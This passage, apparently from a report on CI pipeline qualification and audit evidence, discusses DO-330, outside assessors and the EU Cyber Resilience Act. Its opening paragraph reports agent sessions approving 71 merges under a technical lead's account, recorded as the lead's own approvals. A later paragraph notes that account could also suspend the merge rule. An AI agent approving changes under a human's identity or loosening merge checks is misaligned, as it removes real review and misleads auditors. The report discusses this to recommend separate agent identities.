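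Records that look complete could also mislead an auditor. For 71 of the 263 merges mentioned above, the only valid approval came from an agent session using the technical lead's account. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by the lead, and Manji expects an auditor to read them that way. This is a company's prediction before its audit, so it does not establish what an auditor would accept.

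A specialist assessor such as Exida is closer to an aviation authority, because it judges a tool against a published safety standard. Its certificate matters commercially where customers ask for it. But pipelines change often, so a single assessment is soon outdated. *Towards Continuous Safety Assessment in Context of DevOps* (2021) argues that assessors should review a project frequently instead of certifying everything at once before release. Assessors could use the list of reopening events to decide when to return.

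An internal quality team could respond faster, and DO-330 already relies heavily on one at TQL-5, but keeping that team independent would be difficult. Bashi AI has three engineers, and the lead's account could approve changes, merge them and suspend the merge rule. Manji recommends giving agents their own identities and letting only people change the rule. That would stop agents from changing it, but a manager could still override it.

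The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly requires test evidence but not the qualification of test tools. It covers most products with software sold in the EU, and its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must regularly test and review the security of their products and include test reports in their technical documentation. The documentation must also describe the production process and how the manufacturer validated it, and a regulator might read that requirement as covering the CI pipeline. Authorities can request this documentation and order a product recall.

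The Act is narrower than aviation's rules. It concerns cybersecurity, so a payment service that calculated the wrong fee would not necessarily break it, and it generally does not cover pure web services. Most manufacturers may also assess their own products, although some categories, such as firewalls, need an outside assessment.

A full qualification file makes most sense for software such as that in industrial controllers, medical devices and payment systems, where a false pass could do harm that restoring the previous version would not undo. A firewall maker might have a further reason, because an outside assessor will already examine its product. For a web application that a team can roll back in minutes, running the six groups of seeded faults after each pipeline change would probably provide most of the benefit without a formal file.
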